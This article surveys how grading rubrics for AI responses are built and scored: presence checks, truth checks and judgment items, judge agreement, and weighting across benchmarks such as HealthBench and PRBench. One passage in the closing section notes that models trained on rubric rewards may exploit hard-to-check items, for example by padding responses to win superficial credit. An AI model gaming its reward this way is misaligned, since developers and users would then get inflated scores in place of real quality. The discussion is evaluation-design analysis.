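# Sorting grading-rubric items into verifiable facts and matters of judgment

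## What a rubric item is and what it means to check one

In AI evaluation, a rubric is a list of requirements that a grader applies to a model's response. Developers use rubrics when no program can decide whether a response is right, as with medical advice, essays or research reports. They use the scores to compare models and, increasingly, to provide the reward in training. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines a rubric as a structured set of explicit criteria for assessing model outputs. Each requirement is a rubric item (many papers say "criterion"), and the grader usually records only whether the response meets it. The grader may be a person or a language model, which researchers call a judge.

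Some rubrics are fixed lists used for every prompt. Others are instance-specific, meaning that an author writes a new list for each prompt, as in HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations. Grading with rubrics comes from education, where the word "rubric" has a narrower meaning. In *Appropriate Criteria*, a review of rubrics in higher education, Brookhart (2018) uses the word only for tools that describe work at several levels of quality for each criterion, and calls a list of yes/no items a checklist. Only three of the 51 grading tools in the review were rubrics for a single task. An instance-specific rubric with met-or-not-met items therefore departs somewhat from what teachers mean by the word.

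### From verdicts to a score

Suppose a user writes: "I'm camping at 3,000 metres and my boiled eggs are still runny after the usual time. Why, and what should I do?" An author might write this rubric, with weights to show how much each item matters:

| Item | Weight |
|---|---|
| States that water boils at a lower temperature at high altitude | 5 |
| Gives a correct boiling temperature for 3,000 metres | 3 |
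| Explains the cause clearly enough for a reader with no science background | 2 |

A model responds, in plain words, that air pressure falls with height, so water boils at a lower temperature and the eggs need longer. It adds that water boils at 80 °C at 3,000 metres, when the true figure is about 90 °C. The response meets the altitude item and the clarity item but fails the temperature item. It earns 7 of the 10 points available, a score of 0.7. In general:

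score = (w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Here w is an item's weight, and v is 1 if the response meets the item and 0 if it does not. ResearcherBench, a test of AI research agents, uses this formula on 65 questions with a total of 931 items, about 14 per question. Its weights range from 1 for a nice-to-have to 3 for a core finding.

*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) presents an open-source grading system that also accepts negative weights, for things a response should not contain. Suppose the egg rubric had a fourth item, with weight −4, for telling the user that a spoonful of salt will bring the water back to its sea-level boiling point. If the original response also made this mistake, it would score (7 − 4)/10, or 0.3, because penalties reduce the points earned but not the points available. A judge in this system may also answer that it cannot assess an item. If the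 judge could not assess the temperature item, the original response would score 7/7, or 1.0, under a setting that leaves such items out, and 7/10, or 0.7, under a setting that counts them as zero.

The system sends each item to the judge in a separate request, so that a good impression on one item does not affect the verdict on the next. The three items in the egg rubric all take a yes or a no, but the judge has to do quite different work to answer each one.

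### Three questions inside "checkable"

The altitude item needs a presence check, in which the grader decides whether the response says what the item specifies. This takes only the item and the response, with no knowledge of physics. The temperature item needs a truth check, in which the grader decides whether what the response says is correct in the case at hand. The grader must know the boiling point of water at 3,000 metres or look it up. The clarity item is a judgment item, meaning that its verdict depends on a standard of quality that competent graders may apply differently, and they cannot settle how clear the response must be by looking things up.

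Chen and colleagues list verifiability among the four core properties of a rubric, meaning that its items allow "independent and reproducible evaluation". That is a sensible aim for all three kinds of item, but using one word for it obscures the differences in what a grader has to do. The rubric types in their survey reflect these differences better: some rubrics extract explicit constraints from the user's instructions, some compare a response with outside knowledge, and some rate facets of quality. These types correspond roughly to presence checks, truth checks and judgment items, although the survey sorts whole rubrics by where their standards come from, and one rubric can easily mix all three kinds of item.

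Authors can often turn one kind of item into another. The temperature item becomes a presence check if the author rewrites it as "States that water boils at about 90 °C at 3,000 metres". The author does the truth check once, while writing, and graders then only compare each response with the stated figure. This makes grading less work and more consistent, but any mistake by the author affects every verdict. If the author wrote 85 °C by mistake, graders who followed the rubric faithfully would mark down every response that gave the correct figure.

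The borders are not sharp, either, because checking whether an answer states something can require a small judgment about paraphrase. Most graders would accept "the water never gets as hot up there" as stating that water boils at a lower temperature, but a strict one might not. Similarly, "about 90 °C" requires the grader to judge how far off a number can be.

A yes/no item can also leave more to the grader's judgment than its form suggests. Chen and colleagues describe the smallest kind of item as one where the grader answers "whether" rather than "how much". That description fits the altitude item. The clarity item has the same form, but clarity comes in degrees, so the grader must decide how much is enough before answering yes or no. The level descriptions that Brookhart requires of a true rubric would help the grader somewhat with that decision, but a bare yes/no item omits them.

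### What disagreement can mean

The sorting matters most when two graders disagree. If they agree on what the temperature item means but give different verdicts, at least one of them is wrong, and adding graders will usually help. If three graders are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 90% of the time; with five graders, it is right about 94% of the time. Better graders or a table of boiling points would also help. These percentages don't hold if the graders share a misconception, which is a particular worry with judges trained on similar data. Rao and Callison-Burch support panels of different models partly for this reason, and cite evidence that such panels outperform single judges in some settings.

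Suppose the graders disagree about the clarity item, though none of them has made a mistake. Six in ten think an explanation is clear if an attentive adult could follow it. The other four in ten think a reader with no science background needs to be told what air pressure is, which the response never explained. A majority vote will still produce a verdict, and a larger panel will produce it more reliably. Three graders drawn at random would pass the response about 65% of the time, and a panel of about a hundred would nearly always pass it. Enlarging the panel gives a more precise measure of which standard is more common among graders. The final "met" does not record the other standard, so a reader of the score cannot tell this case from one in which a few graders were careless.

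Disputes about facts and disputes about standards suggest different remedies. For a factual dispute, the organiser can add graders, train them or give them references. For a dispute about standards, the organiser has to choose a standard and write it into the item, or report the split. Seeing the graders' reasons helps, and Rao and Callison-Burch's software keeps each judge's written explanation for this purpose, although they warn that a model's explanation may be a rationalisation.

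In the same work, from early 2026, Rao and Callison-Burch had two judges, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, grade three research agents on every item in ResearcherBench. The judges gave different verdicts in 21.5% of cases. The rate was 27.9% on items about critical analysis and 14–15% on items about enumeration or depth. Unsurprisingly, judges agree more often on whether a response lists certain things than on whether it analyses them well. The low rate for depth is harder to explain, since depth sounds like a matter of quality. The researchers grouped the items by keywords, with some items in more than one group, and a keyword is a rough guide to what a grader has to decide.

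The two judges also differed in how high they scored. On the same responses and items, OpenAI's research agent averaged 0.62 with Claude as judge and 0.77 with Gemini. This gap may well come from one judge applying a stricter standard, but the scores alone don't rule out error.

In practice it is hard to tell which remedy a case needs. Rao and Callison-Burch also tested a judge on college chemistry answers that human graders had already marked item by item. Gemini 3 Flash matched the human verdicts on 78.0% of 819 decisions, and on 80.7% after seeing five graded examples. The examples may have corrected misreadings of the chemistry, shown the judge how strict these graders were, or both, and either effect would raise the figure.

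### Agreement, kappa and truth

Raw agreement can make an item look more reliable than it is. If 90% of responses meet an item, two graders who each mark "met" at random 90% of the time, without reading the responses, will agree on 82% of cases. Researchers therefore often report kappa, which is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance.

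Correcting for chance agreement can lower the figure a lot. The two judges on ResearcherBench agreed on 78.5% of verdicts, with a kappa of 0.53. On a rubric for students' oral presentations listed by Brookhart, graders chose exactly the same level 66% of the time, with a kappa of 0.36. They landed within one level of each other 98% of the time, and kappa for that looser kind of agreement was 0.80. Comparing two kappas therefore requires knowing what counted as agreement in each. In a test of chatbot conversations, Rao and Callison-Burch report 0.64 for a yes/no item on factual accuracy and 0.72 for a five-way rating of naturalness. The higher figure doesn't show that naturalness is easier to check, because only that figure gives partial credit for near misses.

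High kappa is good evidence that graders can apply an item consistently. Some authors have equated this consistency with objectivity. *On defining subjective and objective measurements*, a short article on terminology, quotes the methodologist Fred Kerlinger, who defines an objective procedure as one "in which agreement among observers is at maximum". By that definition, the mistaken item about 85 °C is fully objective, because every grader would reach the same wrong verdict. Agreement is evidence that an item is checkable, but whether the verdicts are true depends on the item's content and on what the graders know, and finding out requires a source other than the graders.

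Low agreement does not show that a question has no factual answer. Ten campers asked for the boiling point of water at 3,000 metres might give several answers, although it can be measured.

### The older debate in education and medicine

Researchers who observe school lessons faced the same problem long before language models. In 1971 Barak Rosenshine and Norma Furst reviewed studies of what effective teachers do, and sorted the measures in them by how much the observer had to infer. *Teaching Behavior and Student Achievement* (Barrick and Thoron, 2016) describes low-inference measures as counts of specific, relatively objective behaviours, such as how often a teacher repeats a student's idea or how long the teacher waits for an answer. High-inference measures, such as clarity or warmth, require the observer to draw a conclusion from a series of events. The two kinds closely parallel presence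 checks and judgment items. Truth checks have no obvious place in the scheme, because an observer can count a teacher's explanations without knowing whether any of them is correct.

Later work treats inference as a matter of degree. Strong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Should Teacher Observation Systems be Used for Making High-Stakes Decisions?*, list five judgments that a rubric can require of an observer: whether a behaviour is an example of what the item describes, which of the listed parts are present, what qualifiers such as "appropriate" or "effectively" mean, what the teacher intended, and where the behaviour falls on the scale. They define a rubric's inference load as the number of these judgments divided by the number of items. Two systems widely used in Texas had loads of 3.6 and 3.1, while RATE, which members of the team had designed around counting behaviours, had a load of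 1.0.

They then randomly assigned 18 experienced raters to the three systems and had them score videos of 30 mathematics lessons. The raters using RATE, who counted behaviours, agreed least, although they should have agreed most if less inference meant more agreement. On a measure of how similarly raters ranked the lessons, where 1 is perfect agreement, RATE reached 0.27 and the other two systems 0.36 and 0.38. RATE better predicted how much the pupils learned, with a correlation of 0.29 against roughly zero for the others, but with so few lessons that figure was not statistically significant. The systems also differed in training, calibration and scoring, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of inference, but it is evidence against assuming that raters will agree on items because they call for counting.

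Medical educators had reached a similar conclusion about examinations of clinical skill, where checklists were replacing examiners' overall impressions. In *Pitfalls in the pursuit of objectivity*, Van der Vleuten, Norman and de Graaff (1991) distinguished objectivity, the goal of measurement free from subjective influence, from "objectification", a set of strategies for reducing measurement error. They reviewed studies comparing objectified methods with subjective ones and concluded that objectified methods do not inherently give more reliable scores. Later evidence is mixed. In *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography* (2013), a study of 45 physicians performing heart ultrasound, the checklist was more reliable than the overall rating, but it scored items on a five-point scale, whereas most checklists use yes or no.

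Beyond reliability, van der Vleuten and colleagues warned that objectified methods can make the content of a test trivial and distort how students study. Norman, van der Vleuten and de Graaff (1991), in a companion paper with the same title, discussed the consequences for validity, efficiency and acceptability. *Correlation between task-based checklists and global rating scores* (2025), a study of clinical examinations in Saudi Arabia, describes a related trade-off in which checklists add objectivity but often don't show why a student did badly, while overall ratings are open to bias.

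Brookhart's example of essay criteria applies directly to rubrics for AI. A grader can check "has three sources" by counting, but Brookhart says this criterion mis-measures learning because it measures whether students followed directions. The better criterion is "uses a variety of relevant, credible sources", though two careful graders could easily disagree about whether an essay meets it.

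## Labelling items by the quality they test

Large rubric benchmarks usually label each item with a quality axis, which is the quality the item tests, such as accuracy or clear communication, rather than with the kind of check it needs. In the egg rubric, the temperature item would probably go under accuracy and the clarity item under communication. The altitude item could go under accuracy, because it concerns physics, or under completeness, because it checks whether the response includes something.

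### HealthBench and its five axes

OpenAI built HealthBench from 5,000 health conversations. The user may be a layperson or a health professional, and each conversation ends with a message that the model under test must answer. In *Health-SCORE*, Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026) report that 262 doctors from 60 countries and 26 specialties contributed to the benchmark. *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical tests that includes HealthBench, gives the number of unique items as 48,562, or about ten per conversation. Doctors wrote most of these items for a single conversation each. HealthBench also has 34 standard items that recur across 3,671 conversations and cover critical behaviours such as referring emergencies. Several doctors validated these standard items.

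HealthBench labels conversations and items separately. A conversation has a theme, such as emergency referrals or global health, and an item has one of five axes. Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, define the axes as follows:

| Axis | What its items test |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Whether the response is factually correct and fits current clinical knowledge, and whether it signals uncertainty when the evidence is unclear |
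| Completeness | Whether it includes all the essential and relevant information, such as key steps, risks and next actions |
| Context awareness | Whether it responds to cues such as the user's role, region or earlier messages, and asks for missing information when necessary |
| Communication quality | Whether it is clear, well structured and technical to the right degree for this user |
| Instruction following | Whether it does what the user specifically asked, such as using a certain format, without compromising medical safety |

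### The checks behind each axis

Much of the accuracy axis consists of truth checks, such as whether a recommended dose is correct. Signalling uncertainty is harder to classify. A grader can look up how strong the evidence is, but needs a standard to decide how much doubt a response should express. In one HealthBench conversation, the user demands a final cause for a headache and refuses to give any more information. An item for that conversation tests for "appropriate hedging". Two careful doctors could easily disagree about whether a list of possible causes, with advice to see a professional, hedges enough or too much.

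An accuracy item can also cover more than accuracy. In a worked example from Ravichandran and colleagues, a clinician wants a note about a man with raised blood pressure, and the accuracy item requires the response to be factually correct, safe and complete. The grader has to check every claim in the note and then decide what a complete note would contain, even though completeness is a separate axis.

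Before a grader can check whether a response is complete, someone has to decide what is essential. In HealthBench, a physician usually does this while writing the item. One rubric concerns a haemophilia patient whose blood pressure keeps dropping after a joint bleed. A grader with no medical training could apply its item "Mentions fluid resuscitation". Another item asks for specific dosing of the replacement clotting factor. A response that gives a dangerous dose could meet this item as worded, because the grader only has to find a dose. The model would lose no points for the error unless another item covers the correct amount.

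The wording of a completeness item also affects how much judgment the grader must use. In a conversation about a patient with drug-resistant tuberculosis and falling oxygen levels, a completeness item requires an emergency referral to appear "early and clearly", which the grader has to judge. The haemophilia rubric requires much the same thing within the first one or two sentences, which a grader can check by counting sentences.

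For context awareness, a grader can easily see whether a response asks a clarifying question, but has to judge whether the question was necessary. The tuberculosis rubric requires this judgment because one of its items penalises seeking unnecessary context. Other signs of context awareness require the grader to check a fact, such as whether a recommended drug is available in the user's country.

Communication quality is mostly a matter of judgment, but some of its features can be counted. An author could ask for a summary of under 100 words, or for an explanation of every abbreviation. For instruction following, a grader can usually see whether a response is in the requested format, but the proviso about medical safety can require judgment. If a user with chest pain asks for a one-line answer, the grader must decide whether a safe answer can fit in one line.

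So none of the five axes corresponds to a single kind of check. How much work the grader has to do depends more on how specific the item is than on its axis. In a training experiment, Yang and colleagues used the axes as a fixed rubric and compared it with HealthBench's own items. A grader who applies the fixed rubric to the haemophilia case has to decide what a complete answer would include, which a physician has already decided in HealthBench's items.

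Yang and colleagues also used a program to group HealthBench items from conversations about health data by meaning, then corrected the groups by hand. One item about invented patient details and another about invented laboratory results went into the same group. Both require the grader to compare the response with what the user supplied. The researchers wanted to condense the items into a shorter general list of 29, but in this case their grouping matched the grader's task better than an axis would.

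### How other benchmarks divide quality

Four other benchmarks from 2025 have their own schemes, partly because they test different work. *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) has the simplest scheme. Thirty-eight professionals wrote its rubrics for 80 tasks in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting. The tasks resemble work one might give a junior colleague, and most call for a report of several pages. Extraction items test whether the response retrieves the right information, reasoning items test its logic and calculations, and style items cover formatting, clarity and tone.

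Categories this broad fit every field but reveal little about any one of them. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) instead uses separate axes for finance and law, defined with experts. The legal scheme divides correctness into three parts: whether the response states the law accurately, applies it properly to the facts, and follows official procedure. The financial scheme has one axis for accuracy and another for showing formulas, steps and sources, so that a second professional could check the work. Both schemes share four axes: practical utility, handling uncertainty, supplemental insight and instruction following.

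*ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) contains items for grading agents that search the web and produce long reports. Four of its six categories name qualities: synthesis of information, use of references, communication quality and instruction following. The other two, explicit and implicit requirements, depend on whether the user asked for something. If a user asks for an explanation of a medical treatment, an item about its side effects is an implicit requirement, because a well-informed person would expect the report to cover them. These two categories contain most of the benchmark's items, so most items are labelled by the source of the requirement rather than by the quality they test.

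*MoReBench* (2025) covers moral dilemmas where experts can defend more than one conclusion, so its main scores come from the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Fifty-three moral philosophy experts labelled items by their part in that reasoning. "Identifying" means noticing the relevant considerations, "logical process" means explaining how they interact, and "clear process" means setting out the reasoning systematically. Two more labels cover the outcome, which should help the person deal with the dilemma without giving illegal or harmful advice.

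| Benchmark | Tasks | Items | Categories, with some shares of items |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 5,000 | 48,562 | Accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication quality, instruction following |
| ResearchRubrics | 101 | 2,593 | Explicit requirements, implicit requirements, synthesis, references, communication quality, instruction following |
| ProfBench | 80 | 2,448 | Reasoning 62.9%, extraction 34.1%, style 3.0% |
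| PRBench, finance | 600 | 10,264 | Financial accuracy, process transparency, risk and regulatory disclosure, and the four shared axes |
| PRBench, law | 500 | 9,092 | Legal accuracy, application of law to facts, procedural correctness, risk and ethical disclosure, and the four shared axes |
| MoReBench | 1,000 | 23,018 | Identifying 38.6%, logical process 24.2%, helpful outcome 16.1%, clear process 13.1%, harmless outcome 7.9% |

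Categories with similar names can cover different things. In HealthBench, accuracy includes expressing doubt, and context awareness includes asking clarifying questions. PRBench puts clarifying questions and stated assumptions under handling uncertainty. PRBench also counts tailoring an answer to the user's location as instruction following, while HealthBench treats regional constraints as part of context awareness. A model that never expresses doubt would lose accuracy points in HealthBench but might not in PRBench, so comparing its accuracy scores on the two could be misleading.

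### One label, different checks

These schemes contain the same mixture of checks. ProfBench has a style item that reads "Keep Task 3 within 100 words total" and another that reads "Present findings clearly to allow for effective use". A grader can settle the first by counting words, but the second requires judgment.

Most of ProfBench's style items resemble the word limit. Over 70% concern formatting, and about 19% concern clarity and readability, though these percentages are based on only about 73 items. Wang and colleagues had a language model sort the items into these finer categories, using definitions the team had vetted. One style item, from a physics task, has the grader check the result of a calculation. It requires the ratio 232/195, probably because the prompt asked for a fraction in its lowest terms.

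Items with different labels can also need the same check. One chemistry task concerns adding sodium hydroxide to a mixture of two acids. An item labelled "extraction" gives the volume needed to reach a pH of 7, and an item labelled "reasoning" gives the pH once both acids are neutralised. Both state the expected number and a tolerance, so the grader compares the response's number with the expected one. The label "extraction" is odd here, since the response has to calculate the volume.

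Akyürek and colleagues print a finance rubric in which 11 of the 17 items are labelled "practical utility". Most of these items need little more than a presence check, although the label suggests a matter of judgment. The user asks how a bank can keep enough liquid assets during a market shock. One item requires at least three numerical warning triggers, and another requires the response to assign each step to a role, such as the treasury desk or the risk team. The expert already judged whether such details are useful to a bank when choosing what to list.

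The subject of a rubric can be equally misleading. In one *MoReBench* scenario, a climbing team must decide whether to turn back because one member shows early signs of altitude sickness. Philosophers could disagree about the answer, but they would more easily agree on whether a response considers that turning back would jeopardize the team's research funding, which is one of the logical process items. Another item requires the response to weigh at least two competing values. Grading that item takes some judgment, because a response can mention two values without weighing them.

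These benchmarks have so many presence checks partly because of how the items are written. PRBench requires each item to contain all the information a grader needs. In ProfBench, the judge is given the response and the item but not the original prompt, and it cannot search the web. To test accuracy under these rules, an author has to put the correct fact into the item, as in the rewritten temperature item about eggs.

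This changes what an accuracy score measures. PRBench defines legal accuracy as whether a statement of the law is applicable, correct and complete, which a grader would have to fact-check. But one item under that label requires the response to cite *Glik v. Cunniffe*, a 2011 court decision, as the prevailing law on a point about recording the police. A grader only has to look for the citation and the claim about it, so a response that cited the case correctly and then invented two others would still meet the item. Rubric writers can add penalties for mistakes they foresee, and this rubric has one for mentioning a particular unhelpful case, but they cannot list every possible error. A high accuracy score based on such items is good evidence that a response contains the expected facts and weaker evidence that the rest of it is true.

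### Using the labels to find weaknesses

Quality axes work better for their intended purpose of showing where a model does badly. Wang and colleagues tested OpenAI's o3 model with and without the source documents that came with each task. Without the documents, its score fell by 17.1 percentage points on extraction items and 7.0 on reasoning items, and barely changed on style items. One would expect this pattern if experts had applied the labels sensibly, because a model without the documents has to remember or guess what they contain but can still format a report.

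A breakdown by axis can help a developer decide what to fix. Ravichandran and colleagues tested the clinical assistant DR. INFO, which their company makes, on 1,000 of HealthBench's harder conversations. It scored 0.75 for communication and 0.73 for accuracy, but only 0.58 for completeness. If those figures are right, the company would gain more from making the assistant's answers more complete than from making them clearer.

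Axes that are too broad can also hide weaknesses. Akyürek and colleagues automatically grouped PRBench's items by the capabilities they require. On a group of items about international and corporate tax law, GPT-5 scored 0.64 and Grok-4 scored 0.16. An overall score for legal accuracy would average this gap with results on many other subjects.

A category can account for a large share of a benchmark's failures because it has many items, even if agents do no worse on it than on other categories. Sharma and colleagues report that implicit requirements and synthesis together account for 45–50% of the failures of three research agents. Their measure is the share of a task's failed items that belong to a category, averaged over the tasks in which the category occurs. Suppose a rubric consists of 12 implicit items and 4 communication items. If an agent fails half of each, the implicit items account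 for 75% of the failures. The number of items probably doesn't fully explain the 45–50% figure, because explicit requirements are also numerous but account for less than 20% of failures.

Penalties cause another difficulty, because they add nothing to the points available. In some rubrics, all the items on one axis are penalties, so the usual formula gives that axis no score. For comparisons between categories, Akyürek and colleagues therefore use a different formula:

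normalised score = (points earned − N) / (P − N)

P is the total of the category's positive weights, and N is the total of its negative weights. If a category's only item is a penalty of −8, a response that avoids the mistake scores (0 + 8)/8, or 1, and a response that makes it scores 0. The formula also raises scores in categories that mix positive and negative items. With weights of 6 and −4, a response that meets both items would score 2/6, or 0.33, under the usual formula and 6/10, or 0.6, under this one. The same performance could therefore get a category score of 0.6 and an overall score of 0.33.

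For all of these uses, items on the same axis can need different kinds of check. A developer who wants to know how a model handles uncertainty needs to see all the relevant items together. The grader may have to count stated assumptions for some of them and judge whether the tone is too confident for others. Sorting the items by kind of check would separate them.

The benchmark designers also had little reason to label items for checkability, because they meant every item to be checkable. PRBench and MoReBench instruct experts to write objective items, and ProfBench's reviewers looked for items that a grader could answer with yes or no. Some items still fall short. ProfBench's reviewers marked 41.4% of items as needing improvement at some stage, and "Present findings clearly to allow for effective use" remains among the published examples.

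Wang and colleagues found one way to use quality labels in grading itself. Their judge, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, did better on style items, and on physics and chemistry tasks, when it reasoned at length. On other items it did slightly better with less reasoning. Varying the setting accordingly raised the judge's overall rating to 78.2%, compared with 75.4% when it always used long reasoning and 76.7% when it always used short reasoning. The rating rises with agreement with human graders and falls if the judge favours particular models. Some of the gain may be luck, because the researchers chose the settings after seeing results on the same items. They suggest that style items benefit from longer reasoning because many take several steps to check, such as confirming that a report rounds every share price to two decimal places. The same rule might not help in a benchmark where "style" mostly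 meant tone.

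## Labelling items by importance

Quality axes show where a model does badly, but not how much each failure matters. An inaccuracy can be trivial or endanger a patient. Many authors therefore also give each item an importance tier, a label such as "essential" or "optional", and usually base the item's weight on it.

### The tiers in *Rubrics as Rewards*

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained a language model using rubric scores as the reward. They needed rubrics for about 40,000 questions in medicine and science, so they had OpenAI models write them from reference answers. Their instructions for the medical rubrics define four tiers:

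| Tier | Definition | Weight in the written rubric | Weight in training | Share of medical items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essential | Critical facts or safety checks, without which the response is invalid | 5 | 1.0 | 30.7% |
| Important | Key reasoning, completeness or clarity, with a strong effect on quality | 3 to 4 | 0.7 | 34.1% |
| Optional | Helpful style or extra depth | 1 to 2 | 0.3 | 22.1% |
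| Pitfall | Mistakes or omissions that are common for this question | −1 or −2 | 0.9 | 13.1% |

The model that wrote the rubrics gave each item a tier and a number. For simplicity, the researchers replaced the numbers with one fixed weight per tier for training. Optional items are 22% of the medical items but carry only about 9% of the total weight under these fixed weights, while essential items carry 42%. In another version of the training, the judge saw the whole rubric with its tier labels and gave a single rating from 1 to 10, so the labels could affect the reward without fixed weights.

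The "Pitfall" label marks an item as being about a mistake, whether dangerous or slight, so it isn't really a level of importance. The weights reflect this uncertainty about importance. Pitfalls have the smallest weights in the written rubrics but nearly the largest in training.

The sign of a pitfall's weight also changes between the written rubrics and training. In the written rubrics, a pitfall is meant to describe a mistake and lose points, like the egg rubric's item about salt. In training, according to Gunjal and colleagues, pitfall items describe the absence of a mistake ("The response avoids misinformation") and earn points. These conventions are easy to mix up. A pitfall in one of the science rubrics requires that the answer "must not" make a certain false assumption about solubility, yet its weight is −1. A grader who took both the wording and the weight literally would deduct a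 point from every response that avoided the mistake.

### How other benchmarks set weights

ResearchRubrics has human writers weight each item from −5 to 5. Items weighted ±4 or ±5 are mandatory, and the rest are optional. PRBench uses a wider scale, from −10 to 10, with six levels from "critically important" to "critically detrimental". Its rubric writers choose a level first and then a number within its range, which Akyürek and colleagues say makes the weights more consistent. ProfBench has four levels: critical, major, minor and additional.

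The benchmark *LIFESEARCH* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests research agents on 203 tasks from daily life and work, in Chinese and English, using 4,014 expert-written rubric items. Authors give each item a label, "must have" or "nice to have", and a separate weight between 0 and 1. Only the weight affects the score.

The schemes differ in how many minor successes can make up for one major failure:

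| Scheme | Positive weights, from most to least important | Lowest-tier items equal to one top-tier item |
|---|---|---|
| Rubrics as Rewards, in training | 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 (pitfalls 0.9) | 3.3 |
| ProfBench | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 4 |
| ResearchRubrics | 4 to 5, 2 to 3, 1 | 4 to 5 |
| PRBench | 8 to 10, 4 to 7, 1 to 3 | 2.7 to 10 |
| LifeSearch | Any value up to 1, in steps of 0.1 | Depends on the item |

ResearchRubrics and PRBench also grade mistakes by severity. PRBench deducts 1 to 3 points for a slight irrelevance and 8 to 10 for an error that makes the response harmful or invalid. Rubrics as Rewards puts all pitfalls in a single tier, which doesn't separate minor mistakes from serious ones.

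In LifeSearch, the label could still affect scores indirectly, because the judge sees it. The judge's instructions define "must have" as something the response must satisfy and "nice to have" as a bonus. Importance should not affect whether a response meets an item, but a judge might apply a stricter standard to an item marked as a must-have. Wang, Jin and colleagues compared judges with different models, reasoning effort and randomness settings, but report no comparison with the label removed.

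### Essential items in a weighted score

Rubrics as Rewards defines an essential item as one that a response must meet to be valid, but its scoring formula penalizes a missing essential item much less than this definition implies. With the training weights, a rubric with two essential items, three important ones, two optional ones and one pitfall has a total weight of 5.6. A response that misses one essential item and meets everything else scores 4.6/5.6, or 0.82.

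A weighted average can also give the same score to very different responses. Suppose a ResearchRubrics task has three mandatory items worth 5 points each and five optional items worth 2 points each. A response that meets only the mandatory items scores 15/25, or 0.6. A response that meets all the optional items but only one mandatory item also scores 0.6, even though it misses two mandatory items.

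Sharma and colleagues point out that in deployment, a score of 60% could mean dangerous gaps in core requirements or merely a lack of polish, so they looked at failures on mandatory and optional items separately. Most failures on implicit requirements involved optional items, whereas mandatory items accounted for more of the failures on explicit requirements and synthesis. This breakdown is more informative than the overall score for someone deciding whether to use a research agent, provided that the tiers measure importance.

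### Importance and checkability are independent

An item's importance depends on what the user loses if the response fails it. Its checkability depends on what a grader has to do to reach a verdict. Suppose a parent asks how to use an adrenaline injector on a child with a severe allergic reaction. An author could write an item for each combination:

| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
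| Very important | Tells the parent to call an ambulance | Explains the steps clearly enough for a frightened parent to follow |
| Less important | Mentions giving the used injector to the ambulance crew for disposal | Has a reassuring tone |

The ambulance and disposal items are both presence checks, but a child could die if the response omits the ambulance. Clarity and tone are both matters of judgment, but an unclear explanation could be as dangerous as a missing fact. A brusque explanation would still be useful if it were clear.

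One LifeSearch task asks for a comparison of tuition and admissions at two American universities. Its published rubric has a must-have item that requires the response to calculate the midpoint of each range of test scores in a specified way. A nice-to-have item requires a table with one row per university. A grader can check both items without much judgment.

An item can change tier even when the grader checks for the same words. In their instructions for medical rubrics, Gunjal and colleagues use the statement "The final answer is (B)" as an example of an optional item, and later as an example of an essential item for questions whose format requires such a conclusion.

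An author can also make an item easier to check without making it less important. For example, "Puts the steps in order, with one action in each" is easier to check than the clarity item but matters to the parent for much the same reason.

### Authoring rules that link the two

In practice, an item's importance tier is usually related to how checkable the item is. Gunjal and colleagues argue that factual correctness must outweigh secondary qualities such as stylistic clarity, so their definitions put facts and safety checks in the essential tier and style in the optional tier. Items about facts and safety are usually presence checks, because the instructions require each item to contain whatever a non-expert grader needs. One of the examples for the optional tier is a judgment item: "Remains concise and avoids unnecessary detail".

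An item's importance doesn't fully determine whether it is verifiable. The medical instructions also include clarity, a matter of judgment, under "important", although the science instructions don't. Items that add extra depth can be easy to check. One optional example in the science instructions is a concrete illustration of energy conservation, such as a pendulum.

Other benchmarks have a milder version of the same link. PRBench describes its lowest positive level as details that improve "clarity or precision" without affecting core correctness. ResearchRubrics lists stylistic weakness under its mildest penalty. A rubric author who follows these descriptions closely would hesitate to give a style item a high weight, even when style matters a lot, as in a eulogy.

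LifeSearch goes further by linking importance to checkability. Under its guidelines, authors should prefer objective items and reserve unavoidable subjective preferences for optional aspects of a response. If authors follow this rule, a must-have item is probably objective, but a nice-to-have item may be either objective or subjective. For example, one nice-to-have item in a task about the population of a Chinese city is objective, since it requires a source and web address for each figure.

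Under LifeSearch's guidelines, an item that requires one particular example should also be optional if the task has many good answers and the user didn't ask for that example. If a user wants restaurant recommendations, a grader can easily check whether the response names a certain restaurant, but a response that names equally good ones should not fail. A "nice to have" label can therefore mean that the item matters little, that other answers would be just as good, or that graders might disagree about it.

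PRBench, by contrast, requires items to be objective at every level, so rubric writers have to turn subjective qualities into something a grader can check. They can then give these items a high weight. In the finance rubric about a bank's liquid assets, the practical utility items, which mostly check whether the response contains a given element, account for 75 of the 124 points available.

### Should items that are hard to check count less?

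The main argument for giving such items less weight is that disagreement about a heavily weighted item makes scores unstable. Suppose the clarity item in the injector rubric carries 40% of the weight, and graders split over it six to four. The choice of grader then changes the score by 0.4. If the item carried 10% of the weight, the difference would be only 0.1.

Averaging over many tasks reduces this problem if each task has a different grader, chosen at random. With 200 tasks that each had such an item at 40% of the weight, the typical error in the average score would be about 0.014. But benchmarks usually have one judge grade everything. If that judge has an unusually strict standard of clarity, it will lower the scores on many tasks, and adding tasks won't correct this.

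The argument is stronger for training. Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16 responses to each question and used their rewards to update the model. One doubtful verdict on a heavily weighted item could rank a worse response above a better one. Hard-to-check items may also be easier to exploit. The researchers note that reward models trained on overall human preferences tend to reward superficial features such as length and formatting. A judge could make the same mistake when deciding whether an explanation is clear, but padding a response will not help it pass an item about calling an ambulance.

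Statisticians also routinely give less weight to noisier measurements when they combine several measurements of the same thing, such as two thermometer readings of one room's temperature. But the clarity item and the ambulance item measure different things. Reducing the weight on clarity makes the score depend less on whether the response is clear, and does not produce a better estimate of clarity.

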